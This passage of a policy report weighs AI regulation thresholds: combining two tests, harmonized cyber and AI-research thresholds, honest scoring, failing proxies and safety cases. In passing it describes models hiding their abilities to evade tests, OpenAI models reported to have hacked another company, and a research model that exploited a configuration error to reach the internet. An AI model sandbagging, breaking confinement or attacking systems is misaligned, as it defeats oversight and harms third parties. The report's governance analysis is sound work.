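harmless models flagged = 90 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.7

If a flag from either test is enough, then:

dangerous models missed = 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3

harmless models flagged = 90 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 33.3

The "either" rule catches 3.4 more dangerous models than the "both" rule but also flags 30.6 more harmless ones, or nine false alarms for each extra catch. "Either" is therefore better if missing one dangerous model is worse than raising nine false alarms.

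The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty it triggers, so "either" is probably the right rule for a month of extra testing, while "both" may be right for a ban on release. One law could apply each rule to a different duty, using the same two tests.

It could also treat disagreement as a result of its own:

| Flagged by | Models | Of which dangerous | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
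| Both tests | 9 | 6.3 | 70% |
| Only one test | 34 | 3.4 | 10% |
| Neither test | 57 | 0.3 | 0.5% |

With these numbers, a model that only one test flags is exactly as likely to be dangerous as it was before testing, because the two results cancel out. It makes sense to test such models further. Suppose the 34 models in the middle row take a third test, which catches 90% of the dangerous ones, wrongly flags 10% of the rest and makes independent errors. The whole procedure then misses 0.64 dangerous models and flags about 5.8 harmless ones. "Either" would be better only if a miss were more than about 81 times as bad as a false alarm, leaving aside the cost of the third test.

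The weak point of the example is its assumption that the two tests fail independently. A model that deliberately hides its abilities may evade both tests for the same reason. If test B misses every dangerous model that test A misses, the "either" rule misses one model instead of 0.3, and adding B to A produces more false alarms without catching any more dangerous models. A regulator gains most from tests that fail for different reasons. For example, it could pair a test of what the model does when asked with a test of what it can do after a little retraining.

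### One measurement for every company

Researchers and companies have so far agreed more on what thresholds are for than on where to put them. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft created the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as showing when a model's potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. That leaves room for using generalization as a reason to test again. Four months later, its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still treated the choice of baseline as an open question and suggested that common practices across the industry might help.

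*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also distinguishes between extra risk assessment and extra safeguards as requirements a threshold might trigger. The researchers asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and held a public consultation. The survey can show which designs have support, but not whether a particular test detects danger. The answers date from August to October 2024, before most of the models that now make the question urgent.

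Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) go furthest toward proposing specific numbers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want all companies to meet a common minimum, measured the same way, with each company free to be stricter. They use one method for misuse, where a person does harm with a model's help, and another for the automation of AI research.

For misuse, the method estimates how much harm a model would add:

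extra harm = (attacks × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

They add this up over kinds of attack, then multiply the total by a factor for how many people can use the model and how freely. In their illustration, cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, and public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

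Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives defenders. They also compare a yearly total with a $1 billion legal figure that applies to a single incident. But their proposed threshold depends on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, not on the dollar figures. No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Under the proposal, stricter safeguards begin once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero, with the software, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens fixed in advance.

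A common threshold would have mattered that April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same network but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

The rule's statistical requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. The rule takes effect when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, and with the chosen interval, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. This is defensible for a 32-step attack, which a model is unlikely to complete by luck. The more serious risk is failing to detect a model that can complete the attack. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all ten attempts about one time in nine, compared with one time in 800 if the rule requires thirty attempts.

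The proposal doesn't measure generalization, but the obvious place to add it is the estimated chance of success, which comes from one network even though real networks differ. An evaluator could build several new networks of similar length and use the success rate on those. A model that succeeds in six of ten attempts on the known network and none on the new ones is less of a threat than its original score suggests, while one that does equally well on both warrants a wider margin.

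For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a defensible numerical threshold yet. No single existing test covers a whole attack, leaves room for models to score higher than they do now, and has support from several companies. There have also been too few attacks to check an estimate against. They suggest that experts estimate how much a model improves an attacker's odds of success at each stage, and that a threshold count only improvements at the stages that now stop most attackers.

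For the automation of AI research they don't estimate harm at all. They measure how fast a company's models improve on a capability index:

speed = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two models

A company crosses the threshold if this speed is at least five times the earlier trend over at least three months. The figure comes from the companies' own policies. Five times the normal speed for a quarter of a year gives one extra year of progress, and so does Anthropic's standard of double speed for a whole year. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model released 134 days before it, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five.

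This threshold is backward-looking, and acceleration from any cause could meet it, including a company's purchase of more chips. Whether the threshold is met could also depend on the choice of index, as the 2026 mismatch between OpenAI's pretraining loss and the main capability indices suggests.

Nobody could enforce a common minimum today. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no shared standard. Koessler and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which regulators set the acceptable level of risk and companies work out the capability thresholds that follow from it. Companies would be free to find cheaper safeguards, but outsiders would still have trouble comparing one company with another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* calls for a more standardized approach, because the current variety makes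 the overall risk hard to see.

### Keeping the score honest

If a high score brings stricter duties, developers will want to score low, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, and the test has to account for that incentive.

Someone other than the developer should write and hold the test questions. Once a model has seen a set of questions, the evaluator should treat that set as public and use a new one for the next model. Testing the previous model on the new set too keeps the scores comparable. The evaluator can then publish the old set so outsiders can check it for faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified.

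The evaluator also has to draw out everything the model can do, using a version without the usual refusals, the best supporting software available and a realistic token budget. In the network test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. A result of zero therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the budget with it. A regulator could also reopen a result if someone later gets a much higher score with ordinary tools, which would give the developer a reason to help the evaluator test the model thoroughly.

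All this takes more access than evaluators usually have. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. The case for outside judgment had grown stronger in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported experts' view that the OpenAI models that hacked another company may have crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own policy. Nobody outside a company can settle whether a threshold was crossed while the company interprets its own thresholds.

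A score also needs a stated margin of error, and the rule has to specify which end of the margin counts. Suppose the cut-off is 65% and a model gets 60% of 200 questions right. Its true rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 67%. If the duties begin when the upper end reaches the cut-off, this model is covered, and its developer has a reason to pay for a longer test. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the range would narrow to 57% to 63%, and the model would be exempt. If the lower end counts, a developer benefits from a short test with a wide margin, so the regulator has to set the number of questions.

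### Proxies that stop working

Even a well-run test will eventually stop measuring what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, is named for what happens when a rule relies on a proxy for its purpose and meeting the proxy no longer serves that purpose.

American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so the government raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then raising it no longer helped, because anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The measure still stayed in force until 2006.

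Past thresholds have failed in two ways, and a generalization threshold could fail in both. The cut-off can become too low while the measure still works, as would have happened to almost any cut-off on ARC-AGI-3 chosen in spring 2026. Updating the number fixes that. The measure itself can also stop being relevant to the rule's purpose, for example if developers train models on thousands of similar games, and then no cut-off will work.

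Writing a particular technology into a law is riskier still. In 1992 Congress set detailed rules for home copying of music, assuming that digital tape recorders would become the main way to do it. The law's definitions left out computer hard drives, so when an early MP3 player came out, a court found that the law didn't cover it. The law was obsolete within six years. A statute that names one puzzle benchmark could easily become obsolete in the same way.

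*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer stand-ins, stating the purpose in the law, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports the first suggestion, recommending that regulators target uses and impact. That is hard to do when nobody has identified the danger, so some stand-in is probably unavoidable here.

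The law could easily include a statement of purpose saying that the test exists to find models whose dangerous abilities other tests may miss. A regulator would then have a stronger case against a developer that had trained its model to do badly on puzzles. According to the article, though, there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

Reviews are useful only if they can lead to changes, and the article notes that American agencies often treat them as a formality. A serious review would measure how many of the models that later proved dangerous had been flagged by the test. The estimate would be imprecise for years. If the test had flagged seven out of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

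An expiry date would put more pressure on the regulator. The generalization measure could lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed or replaced it, while the compute and capability thresholds stayed in force. Agencies can act quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under American export limits, the Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2023 that took effect in less than a week. But that rule came a year after the original limits, and an AI company can release several models in a year.

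### Making the developer argue its case

Instead of a score, a rule could also require the developer to argue that its safeguards will hold even in untested conditions. Other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that frontier AI developers write safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

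OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026. That month, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Then, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, after what The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls a security overhaul.

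*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes the procedure in these guidelines. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the documentation then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, the company has to carry out a plan to pause the affected runs.

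The dissenting report and the individual veto improve on a committee that reads a finished document and approves it. But the author, the critic and the people with the veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, but the guidelines as reported give them no veto.

A deeper problem is deciding what counts as evidence about conditions nobody has tested. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests in all of the 100 languages it understands. The developer tests 20 of them, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If refusals failed in 12 of the 100, the sample would miss all 12 about 6% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the number is no higher than that. This inference depends on having a full list of languages to sample from. No such list exists for the situations a model may meet,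 and a sample of the situations people have thought of leaves out the unforeseen ones, which are the ones that matter here.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused its long-running model because of failures that its existing tests had missed. A safety case based on those tests would therefore have been wrong, even if made in good faith. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

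A developer can avoid part of this problem by arguing that the model is confined rather than that it behaves well. If the model runs on machines with no route to the internet, the argument depends on the model being unable to find a way out, not on how it acts in strange situations. But the September incident began with a route that nobody had meant to leave open. The argument also stops applying once the company sells access to the public.

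Companies may not do the work at all. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, predicts that they won't produce safety cases that justify high confidence. It noted that Anthropic had said it intended to keep risks acceptably low but had not clearly committed to making such a case. OpenAI's guidelines go further, but they are voluntary and the company expects them to change.

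A legal duty to write a safety case would still need a threshold, because few small developers could afford one. The rule could use compute or a capability test to set that threshold, and evidence of generalization to determine when a developer has to write a new safety case. If a new model does much better than the last one on networks it has never seen, the developer shouldn't be able to reuse its earlier argument that the model can't break out.
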